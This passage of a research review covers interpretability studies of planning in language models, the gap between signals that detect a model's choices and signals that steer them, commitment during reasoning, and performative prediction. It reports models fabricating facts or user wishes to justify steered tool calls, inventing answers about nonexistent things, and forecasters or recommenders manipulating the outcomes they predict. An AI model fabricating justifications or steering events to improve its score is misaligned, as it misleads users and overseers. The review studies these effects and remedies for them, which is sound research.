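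Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. But Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when they stopped later positions from attending to only the line break or only the rhyme word. It failed when they blocked both. The line break seems to hold a second copy of the information, which the model can do without if it can still attend to the rhyme word.

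A copy of a rhyme sound records a constraint from the first line, but it isn't necessarily a plan, because the model may still have many words to choose from. On this point the Haiku experiment is stronger than the later ones, because its edit changed one word into another with the same rhyme sound ("rabbit" and "habit"). Ma and Rui acknowledge that their patches don't establish whether Gemma normally uses the copy at the line break or only responds when someone inserts a different one.

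### Planning and improvising in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a test that applies to any text. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a later word, and if suppressing the feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between and removes the later word. The model counts as improvising if the feature affects the later word only immediately before the model writes it.

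A good rhyme is not evidence that a model planned it. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than the ones that responded at the line break, followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but none of its features passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where clues about sound seem to have combined with clues about compulsion, such as "had to".

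The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short tasks the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the rest neither label. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Python counts from zero, so the program needed a "1" near the end of the line to select that item. A feature for "1" was already active several symbols earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted the list wrongly.

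The comma resembles the article "an" because it is correct only if a particular instruction follows. But this test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because it requires only that the words in between change, not that they suit the later word. Once the model had closed the bracket, there was no place left for the "1", so any other edit that closed the bracket would also have removed it. Injecting a "0" and getting a program that correctly sorts by the first item would be better evidence.

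Nainani and colleagues also ran the tasks on the base version of the model, before its developers fine-tuned it to follow instructions. They had kept only tasks that the fine-tuned model solved. The base model solved all 11 tasks in which the fine-tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which it had planned. In one failure, the base model had features for the correct symbol, "2", and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign's features produced the right formula. It seems the base model could already plan but was worse at settling on the right target.

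### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's activations carry information, without using probes. They trained small models on several tasks and compressed groups of activations into a limited number of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code for the prompt and the code for each later step, which is

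I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. For example, if each variable has two equally likely codes and the two variables match 90% of the time, they share 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If they match half the time, they share nothing.

The results depended on the task. In an artificial grammar, where most rules concern neighbouring symbols, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten symbols. In another task, the model was given a list of links between numbered points and had to write a path from a start to a goal. For short paths, with two points between the start and the goal, the activations before the answer shared more information with the second of these than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

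Each of these puzzles had two correct paths and one decoy. When a model trained on next-word prediction had found one correct path, its earlier activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. In a version with longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. This is a more positive result than Sion's search for rejected futures in Gemma, though the information could be a by-product of working out which links lead to the goal. Mutual information is symmetric, and measuring it involves no intervention, so it can't establish which of these signals produced the answer.

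*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* covers much longer distances. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories. A separate model marked the main events and classified each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world around the characters. Probes predicted these types better than chance for at least four events ahead, but predictors that saw only the text of the story so far did about as well, except for the next event. For example, after reading about a quarrel between two friends, a reader can guess that something will soon happen to their friendship.

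The researchers then steered two of the models along the direction a probe had found for changes in relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, a moderately strong push raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 24 points. In Gemma-4-31B, where probes could read these events about as well, both pushes lowered the share and often ruined the text. Even the success in OLMo is weak evidence of planning, because the researchers applied the push at every word. It could have turned each sentence toward relationships as the model wrote it, even if the model prepared nothing in advance.

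### When planning pays

The edits to Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network sent the agent along the long route in nearly every level, and worked far more reliably than most of the edits to language models. In Sokoban, a player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner early on stays there and the level is lost. A writer can usually recover from an early choice, as when someone who has written "a" and then thinks of "accountant" puts "certified" in between.

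The clearest cases of planning in language models are those in which the model must work out a later word to get an earlier one right. The article depends on the noun, the verb on the number, and the comma in the sorting program on the instruction after it. Describing the fox as "small, curious" didn't require working out a later word. In couplets, a model can nearly always find a rhyme at the last moment, and attention heads can look back at the word to rhyme with at any time. Storing a copy of that word at the line break therefore brings little benefit, which may be why only a few models do it.

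Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining gives models little reason to plan. Suppose the text contains "an accountant" and a model gives "an" a probability of 0.2 when planning would have given it 0.8. Its loss on that word is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. But training then supplies the correct "an" from the text, so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. When a model writes by itself, it has to continue from its own mistakes. The Sokoban network also had to continue from its bad moves, because it learned by reinforcement learning from its own games. Hanna and Ameisen expect language models that learn from their own outputs to face more pressure to plan as well.

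The evidence so far is mixed on whether fine-tuning improves planning. Maar and colleagues found that fine-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on their measures of planning. In the Qwen-3 family, however, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", and the fine-tuned models were better only at the task with numbers, which may reflect extra training in mathematics. Larger models did better in nearly all of these experiments, but size isn't enough, since Llama-3.1-70B failed at the line break. All the models here are also much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning, so the negative results are a poor guide to what those newer models do.

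### When the earlier word is wrong

If a model represents "accountant" as a word it will write later, and the text then continues in a way that doesn't fit that word, a prediction should change to match the new text, while a control signal should persist and steer the model to "accountant" by another route. Hanna and Ameisen came close to testing this by supplying the article themselves and checking which noun the model wrote. The larger models wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time after the correct article, but even the best did so only 30–40% of the time after the wrong one.

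In the remaining cases, the model may have dropped the planned noun to fit the article. But the test looked for the noun only in its expected position, so it would probably also have counted "a certified accountant" as a failure. Inserting "certified" to keep "accountant" after "a" is the kind of detour that would suggest a control signal.

In the number task, the smaller models wrote the right number whether the verb was "is" or "are", even when this produced "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to suit the verb, and tended to write "1" after "there is" even when several dogs were left. In these models, agreement with the verb could override the answer to the subtraction, so whatever represented the coming number did not always determine which number they wrote.

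Couplets would allow a better test, because a line of verse can reach its last word in many ways. Researchers could inject the "rabbit" feature at the line break, let the model write a few words, and then replace one of them with a word that fits "habit" much better. If the model still ended the line with "rabbit", without a second injection, the feature would be working as a control signal for that word. If the line ended with "habit", the feature would have been closer to a prediction that also influenced the earlier words.

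## Do the signals that predict a model's choices also produce them?

The signal that best predicts a behaviour may play no part in producing it. Suppose a network gives each input a score equal to a + c, where a and c are independent internal quantities with variances of 1 and 4. A third quantity, b, is an exact copy of c that no later part of the network uses. A researcher who records a and b, but not c, finds these correlations:

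corr(b, score) = 4 / (2 × √5) = 0.89

corr(a, score) = 1 / (1 × √5) = 0.45

Yet raising b by 1 changes nothing, while raising a by 1 raises the score by 1.

This matters for steering because researchers often build a steering direction by subtracting the average activations in one set of cases from the average in another. If the two sets are inputs with high and low scores, and the quantities follow bell curves, the averages differ four times as much in b as in a. A step of length 1 along that direction raises a, and therefore the score, by only 1/√17 = 0.24, because the direction is 76 degrees away from a, which alone controls the score. If c had a variance of 1/4 instead of 4, the two correlations would swap and the angle would shrink to 14 degrees. This method therefore finds a good steering direction only when the quantity the network uses accounts for most of the variation.

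### The angle between detecting and controlling

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured this angle for two behaviours of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. One is that when asked for data in JSON, a common text format, the model always wraps it in the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers took the output weights for the opening brace of plain JSON and subtracted those for the code marks. Activations along the resulting direction separated wrapped from plain answers, and adding the direction at six late layers removed the wrapping every time. None of 100 random directions did so. The angle is zero here only because the researchers used one vector for both detection and control. A detector built from average activations was nearly perpendicular to that vector.

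The other behaviour was inventing answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated made-up things from real ones perfectly, but the model still invented an answer about 70% of the time. For the detecting direction, the researchers used words that open a cautious answer, such as "Unfortunately", and for the controlling one, words that open a refusal, such as "cannot". The cosine of the angle between them was 0.12, which is about 83 degrees. (Two random directions in a space this large are typically about 89 degrees apart.)

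Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detector and the controlling direction did not show how easy a behaviour was to steer. The detectors built from activations were nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction for both behaviours, but only the format was easy to steer. The angle was also between 78 and 83 degrees in all four models they tested, including Llama-3.2-1B, which refused every question about a made-up thing. The exact angle depends partly on the choice of words. "It", for example, counts toward caution in one list and against refusal in the other.

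The steering results are better evidence of a gap between predicting a choice and producing it. Adding the detector built from average activations made Gemma refuse less often, even though that detector separated real from made-up things perfectly. Adding the detector built from cautious words cut fabricated answers from about 70% to 40%. The researchers then rotated this second detector 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, refusals of subtle inventions, such as a treaty that nobody signed, rose from 13% to 60%, and Gemma wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. This doesn't show that the rotation itself helped, because in an earlier comparison on 20 made-up things, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80% and 90%.

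The perfect detector also didn't predict the model's choice. It separated real things from made-up ones, but Gemma invented answers about most of the made-up ones, so the detector was closer to a belief about the question than to a forecast of the answer. To look for a forecast, one would train a probe only on questions about made-up things, to separate those the model refuses from those it answers with an invention. Steering along that probe's direction would fairly test whether the forecast influences the choice.

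### Readable information about money already lost

A similar distinction applies to an experiment on risk. Many people gamble more after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less after they sell the shares and make the loss final. Economists call this the realization effect.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still on paper or already final. They averaged Gemma-3-4B's layer 18 activations for each kind of prompt over 756 pairs, then subtracted the "on paper" average from the "final" average to get a direction. In 91.1% of 756 new pairs, the "final" prompt lay further along this direction than the other prompt in the pair. They then added the direction to the model's activations while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median wager did not change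 at any strength they tried. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed toward "final" or toward "on paper".

The probe detected the status of the outcome, not the effect of that status on risk. The failure to steer would be stronger evidence if the model's wagers normally depended on this status as people's do. But in a separate test without steering, which pooled 25 models, final losses raised wagers instead of lowering them. The researchers also steered at only one layer and one position. A better test would use activation patching between the prompts of a pair, and compare the resulting change in the wager with the normal difference between the two prompts' wagers. If that normal difference is close to zero, there is little for the signal to cause.

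### Steering with a signal that nobody can read

In the example with a + c, the quantity that controls the score is the weaker predictor. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mostly found signals that researchers can steer with but not read, although Nadaf had expected many that they can read but not steer with. The study used function vectors, which capture a task such as "give the capital of this country". To make one, a researcher averages a model's activations on prompts with solved examples and subtracts the average on prompts without them. Adding the result to a new prompt's activations often makes the model perform the task.

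To test readability, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. An answer counted as readable if it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a model's input and output. Steering and the lens were each tested on 12 tasks in 6 models, and a method passed for a given task and model if it succeeded more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations, both methods passed in 58, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one.

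The clearest case was naming capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached an accuracy of 0.880 and the lens only 0.056. Part of this gap comes from the choice of decoder, since a small nonlinear probe reached 0.396, well above a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Such probes closed five of the ten gaps. Scoring may explain some of the rest, because a steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens decodes only the next one.

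The two methods also had different targets, since the vector seems to carry an instruction and the lens is used to detect the answer. Intervening at layer 4 leaves 28 more layers in which the model can look up the capital, so there is no reason to expect "Paris" to be readable in the vector itself. A suitable test of whether the steering signal is readable would be to train a probe to identify the task, then try it on prompts that word the task differently. On the function view, an instruction that makes later layers produce a capital is a good candidate for a control signal, but it doesn't predict which capital they will produce.

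### When reading and steering go together

The language a model answers in can be both read and steered. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of languages and each layer, Srivastav found the direction of variation that best separated sentences in one language from sentences in the other. Adding this direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B turned English answers into Chinese ones, with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. Pushing from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%.

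Deleting the direction is a stricter test of whether the model normally relies on it. In the early and middle layers of the same model, deletion barely changed Chinese answers, but at the last layer it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. So the direction matters at the last layer, while earlier layers seem to have other ways of carrying the language. Pushing the model toward Chinese also reduced its accuracy on 200 simple science questions. A moderate push lowered accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly by spoiling the format of the answers, and a strong push lowered it to zero.

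Even this successful case doesn't establish a control signal in the full sense, because Srivastav renewed the push at every token in the main experiments. Pushing only once, then inserting a sentence in the original language, would show whether the model returns to the new language by itself. If it continued in the language of the latest sentence, the signal would be a running estimate of the text's language that also selects the next word.

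Reading and steering may be related more often than the failures suggest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. This fits the results on format and invention, because Braun measured separation along the direction that steers. The direction that controls format was also a nearly perfect detector, while the refusal direction separated made-up from real things with a ROC-AUC of only about 0.7. Checking how well a candidate steering direction detects a behaviour can therefore give some evidence about how well it will steer, though good detection alone doesn't show that a direction will steer.

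### Choices that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If a probe can read the choice before this reasoning begins, the reasoning may only justify it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could do this in two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service. On two benchmarks, probes on the activations just before the first token of reasoning predicted the decision with ROC-AUC scores above 0.9, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The scores dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and were close to 1 by the end. More than 80% of the time, probes read the same decision at the start as at the end.

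The researchers then took the average early activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before decisions not to call a tool, and steered the models with the difference. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With visible reasoning and the strongest steering, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100.

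When steering flipped a model's decision, the model often invented reasons for the new one. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B had made up facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

These results show that the direction can affect the choice, but not that the early signal determines it. The researchers took the direction from the moment before the reasoning, but they also added it throughout the reasoning. Switching off Qwen3-4B's reasoning also made the model harder to steer. The success rate of the strongest push toward a tool call fell from 62% to 29% on one benchmark and from 53% to 27% on the other. If the reasoning only justified a choice that the model had already made, switching it off shouldn't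 make the choice harder to change. The repeated push probably altered the reasoning, which then changed the decision.

The activations before the first token of reasoning depend only on the prompt, which also limits what any signal at that point can contain. Suppose a model, which picks its words partly at random, calls a tool in 60% of its runs on one prompt. Its activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so a probe could at most estimate the 60% probability, not tell which runs will end in a call. The early signal can only be a leaning on such prompts. When every run ends the same way, it may be a plan to call the tool, or just a record that one of the available tools suits the request.

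Running each prompt many times would separate these two groups. The researchers could then push only once, at the end of the prompt, and not during the reasoning. If that early push changed the decision as often as the repeated pushes did, it would be strong evidence that the early signal helps produce the choice.

### Finding the point where an answer stops changing

On harder problems, the model usually doesn't have the answer when it starts reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer at once, and recorded the answer and its probability. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only cases in which the model failed without reasoning and became much more confident with it. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the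 commitment boundary. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came after 43–68% of the reasoning, depending on the task. In a Gemma-4 model, it often came after only 13–23%.

Before the boundary, models sometimes gave wrong answers that they later revised, and the average probability of those answers was 0.69. A model can therefore be confident in an answer and still change it. After the boundary, models almost never changed their answer, although they kept checking and doubting it in words. Probes could find the boundary from activations well enough to stop the reasoning there, which cut up to 55% of it. The cut was smaller when accuracy mattered more. On one set of mathematics problems, a cautious stopping rule cut 26% of the reasoning and kept 98% of the full accuracy.

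Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they kept only the reasoning up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, 61% of the answers survived. When they kept all the reasoning and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% survived. But when they changed half of the later numbers, only 72% survived. Changes to the later reasoning can therefore overturn more than a quarter of the answers, so the answer isn't fixed at the boundary. The later reasoning normally doesn't change the answer because it normally supports the same one.

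A more exact definition of commitment comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. For a question with two possible answers, they calculate at every token how probable the model would make each answer if it came next. The measure is

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the two answers' combined probability. The model commits at the earliest token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ never favours the other answer before the verdict. If δ runs 1, −1, 3, 1, 4 and the model then writes "yes", it committed at the third value.

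Qwen3-4B had to decide, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and fill in a fixed five-line template that ended with the verdict. Across four versions of the task, it committed to its verdict an average of 17 to 31 tokens before writing it. In a version about comparing sums, 84% of its verdicts were correct, but it also committed early to eight wrong ones, so the measure tracks the verdict the model is going to write, whether or not it is correct.

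Some of this lead comes from the template. In the parity task, the fourth line already states whether the sum is even or odd, so a reader of that line also knows the verdict before it appears. The definition has a more general weakness, which is that it looks back from the end. Suppose a leaning has a 10% chance of reversing at every token, however long it has lasted. Looking back from the verdict, the last reversal will on average be

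(1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9 tokens

earlier, and the definition could date a commitment there even though the leaning was never becoming more stable. In the parity task, δ changed sign 4.3 times on average in the 43 tokens before the verdict, which is about this rate. The actual lead averaged 17.4 tokens, so the preference did settle down, but perhaps half of the lead needs no commitment to explain it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change δ by steering. Their strongest intervention moved it an average of 0.115 in the intended direction, but the typical distance to the other answer was about 2.6, and no final verdict changed. Shifts this small can't show whether δ would persist under a stronger intervention. Editing the template would be more informative, for example by changing "even" to "odd" in the fourth line. If the model still wrote "Verdict: yes", its verdict would not depend on that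 line. If the verdict changed, δ was a forecast that relied on the model's written working.

### Overturning a settled choice

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, come closest to testing whether a settled choice can be overturned. They had gpt-oss-20b collect a key and open a door in a small maze. They first used probes to decode the agent's beliefs about its situation and compared these with what it did. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best move given the decoded belief. For example, suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is in one cell and 20% that it is in another. If moving left is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, its expected value is 1.6. If the agent instead makes a move worth 1 from either cell, the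 gap is 0.6.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes became worse at decoding the agent's position, and their accuracy in unfamiliar situations fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, so better decisions didn't seem to require a belief that was easier to decode. However, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The gap may have shrunk partly because the values fit the later moves better.

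Okcu and colleagues tracked how decisions formed by interrupting the agent's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and forcing it to choose a move. The probability of the move that the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, and the median decision settled 0.49 of the way through. If six changes were spread evenly over the reasoning, the last would come about 0.86 of the way through on average, so the preference did become more stable with time. When the agent also announced its choice in words, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier.

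Of 682 changes in the model's preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in the correctness of any of six reports about the maze. So the preference usually didn't change because the model had corrected a mistake about the key, the door or the nearby walls.

Added text easily overturned the settled preference. The researchers inserted a sentence saying that the second most likely move was correct, then forced the model to choose. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model switched to the suggested move every time. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the model mostly favoured the move that belonged to that reasoning.

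Edits to activations did much less. From activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning, a probe could read how decisive the model was, meaning how far it favoured one move over the rest. Pushing these activations toward a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations in this window with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The signals in the window may still affect the choice despite these results, because decisiveness doesn't indicate which move the model prefers, and the model could still use the earlier reasoning, which the researchers had left in place.

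The early preference in the maze therefore looks more like a leaning that strengthens than a commitment that resists change. But the researchers forced a move immediately after the added sentence, so the model had no chance to return to its original choice. A better test would let the model continue reasoning before it moves. If the preference were a commitment, the model should tend to return to the original move. If it were a forecast based on the reasoning so far, it should change with the new sentence and stay changed unless further reasoning gave grounds to reverse it.

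A return to the original move could also mean that the model had worked out the best route again. Researchers could rule this out by using positions where two moves lead to the goal equally fast. Working out the route again would then give the model no reason to favour the original move, so if it kept returning to that move after a single sentence pushing it the other way, it would be treating its earlier choice as a target. Adding the same sentence before the preference had settled would show how often the model ends up choosing that move anyway.

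## Does training for accuracy create a system that steers events?

If a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts, for example, change which roads people take. The corridor display in the first section was performative too. Nobody had designed it to attract people, but training for accuracy might produce a system that exploits such effects, because changing an event is one way to make a forecast of it come true.

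Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest expected loss on a fixed distribution of data. When predictions are performative, each model produces its own distribution. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. If ℓ is the loss, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], for data Z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model again, so it is a fixed point of retraining. Similarly, a single forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes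 that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

### A forecast that scores better by being wrong

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a new online game will become popular, and people join partly because they expect others to. After the report, the game's probability of success is

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

The only fixed point is 0.5. If the penalty is the squared error, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² when the game succeeds and p² when it fails, so the expected loss is

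q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

The self-consistent report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, while reports of 0 and 1 each have an expected loss of 0.1. Both 0 and 1 are miscalibrated, since the game succeeds 10% of the time after a report of 0 and fails 10% of the time after a report of 1.

The same loss can be written as q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where the first term measures how uncertain the event is and the second how far the report is from the truth. Moving the report from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.01 to the second term but cuts the first from 0.25 to 0.09. A forecaster that uses its influence on events to improve its score will therefore make them more predictable, but the score does not favour success over failure.

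Whether training for accuracy creates a system that steers events depends on how the training calculates its corrections. Say the report is 0.6, so the game succeeds with probability 0.58. Ordinary gradient descent treats the 0.58 as fixed. The slope of the loss is 2 × (0.6 − 0.58) = 0.04, so training lowers the report. If the calculation also includes the report's effect on the game, the slope is 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.6 = −0.12, so training raises the report. Repeated small steps move the report to 0.5 in the first case and to 1 in the second, although the loss function is the same.

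Retraining also leads to 0.5 here. If the first report is 0.9, the next two are 0.82 and 0.756, and each retraining shrinks the distance to 0.5 by a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge.

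A stable forecast isn't necessarily useful. The report of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but only because the game has become as unpredictable as a coin toss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass strict calibration tests, but that some of these predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods that minimise performative risk directly. A company that only wants a lower loss may welcome these methods, but in the game example, minimising performative risk means reporting 0 or 1.

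A developer can't measure this influence just by comparing reports with outcomes, because better games would get higher reports and succeed more often. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention tests to detect whether predictions affect the outcomes they predict.

### Why proper scoring rules don't guarantee honesty

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when forecasts can't affect events, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both strictly proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues consider forecasts that do affect events. There, a fixed point is a report that matches the forecaster's beliefs after the report's own influence is taken into account. They prove that for every strictly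 proper rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reports affect events, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

They also show that, for squared error and a yes-or-no event, the best report can differ from the resulting probability by at most half the slope. The slope is how much the event's probability changes per unit of change in the report. In the game example the slope is 0.8, so the bound is 40 percentage points, and the actual error is 10. Weaker influence can cause an error just as large. If q is 0.7 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 0.875, but the best report is 1, after which the event happens 90% of the time. In their simulations with two outcomes, the bound was tight for slopes up to 0.5.

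For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that keep the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. But these rules penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. With more than two outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. The researchers simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes and a linear response to the report. On average, the best report was 0.10 from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point, in straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. These worlds are too artificial to indicate how much influence a real forecaster has, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to rare cases.

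Their alternative is to hold the event's probability fixed while choosing the report, then update the probability and repeat. Retraining works this way and leads to honest reports when it converges.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

If people act on a forecast, there is sometimes no accurate forecast to give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which policymakers order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases exceeds one-half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. Any forecast above one-half is then wrong because nobody falls ill, and any other forecast is wrong because many people do. The solution is to make separate forecasts for what will happen with and without distancing, since both are correct whatever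 the policymakers decide.

Conditional forecasts create a different problem if the forecaster's score depends on the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the risk from 90% to 20%. The single forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients die.

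Suppose the unit instead asks for conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the doctors give extra care, the risk is 20% and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it correctly reports a 90% risk without extra care but falsely reports a higher risk with it, the doctors withhold the care and the expected squared error is only 0.09. Nobody finds out that the forecast for extra care was false, because no patient gets that care.

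Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other. If one of them steers the doctors toward a more predictable treatment, the others' scores improve just as much, so it gains no advantage. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, this scoring makes honest reporting an equilibrium and lets the decision-maker identify the best action. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the decision. The same training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive for it did.

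### Selecting learners by outcomes they influenced

In the game example, gradient descent led away from manipulation because it ignored the report's effect on the game. Adding a step that selects among learners can make training respond to that effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with small learners using population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

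In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But predicting above 0.5 for one number removed all the variation in the other at the next step. Such a prediction added at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but made the next prediction easier. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never exploited this effect. Learners trained with population-based training in large populations often did, because the selection step copied learners that had made their own task easier.

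The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. Because the agents trained only on the current reward, they should have learned to defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation here too.

Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action, failed this test without any selection among learners. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. When an agent keeps repeating its actions, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves, so it credits the current move with a reward that the previous move earned. The agent mistook this correlation for an effect and therefore acted as if it were seeking future rewards. A developer therefore can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour just by rewarding immediate results.

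Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict which type of article each user would click. Users became more interested in the types of article they were shown, and those who disliked the recommendations tended to leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers had built the users' responses into the simulation, so the results are evidence about what selection can exploit, not about how much real recommenders change people.

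To remove the incentive, they moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's manipulation mostly benefited the next learner to arrive. This worked well in both tests, apart from some cooperation in small populations, but it did not work in the news simulation.

### What fixed data leave undecided

Consequence-invariant training gives a learner no reward for influencing events, but what the learner will do once its forecasts have effects is less clear. Suppose 30% of games succeed when nobody publishes a forecast, and a network learns from records of such games. Once deployed, it might report 30%, as though nobody would read the report. It might instead report 50%, which is the fixed point, or 100%, which has a better expected score than either. All three policies fit the records equally well. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi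 and Johannes make the general point that such data contain no examples of a forecast affecting its outcome, so they don't determine how the system will generalise.

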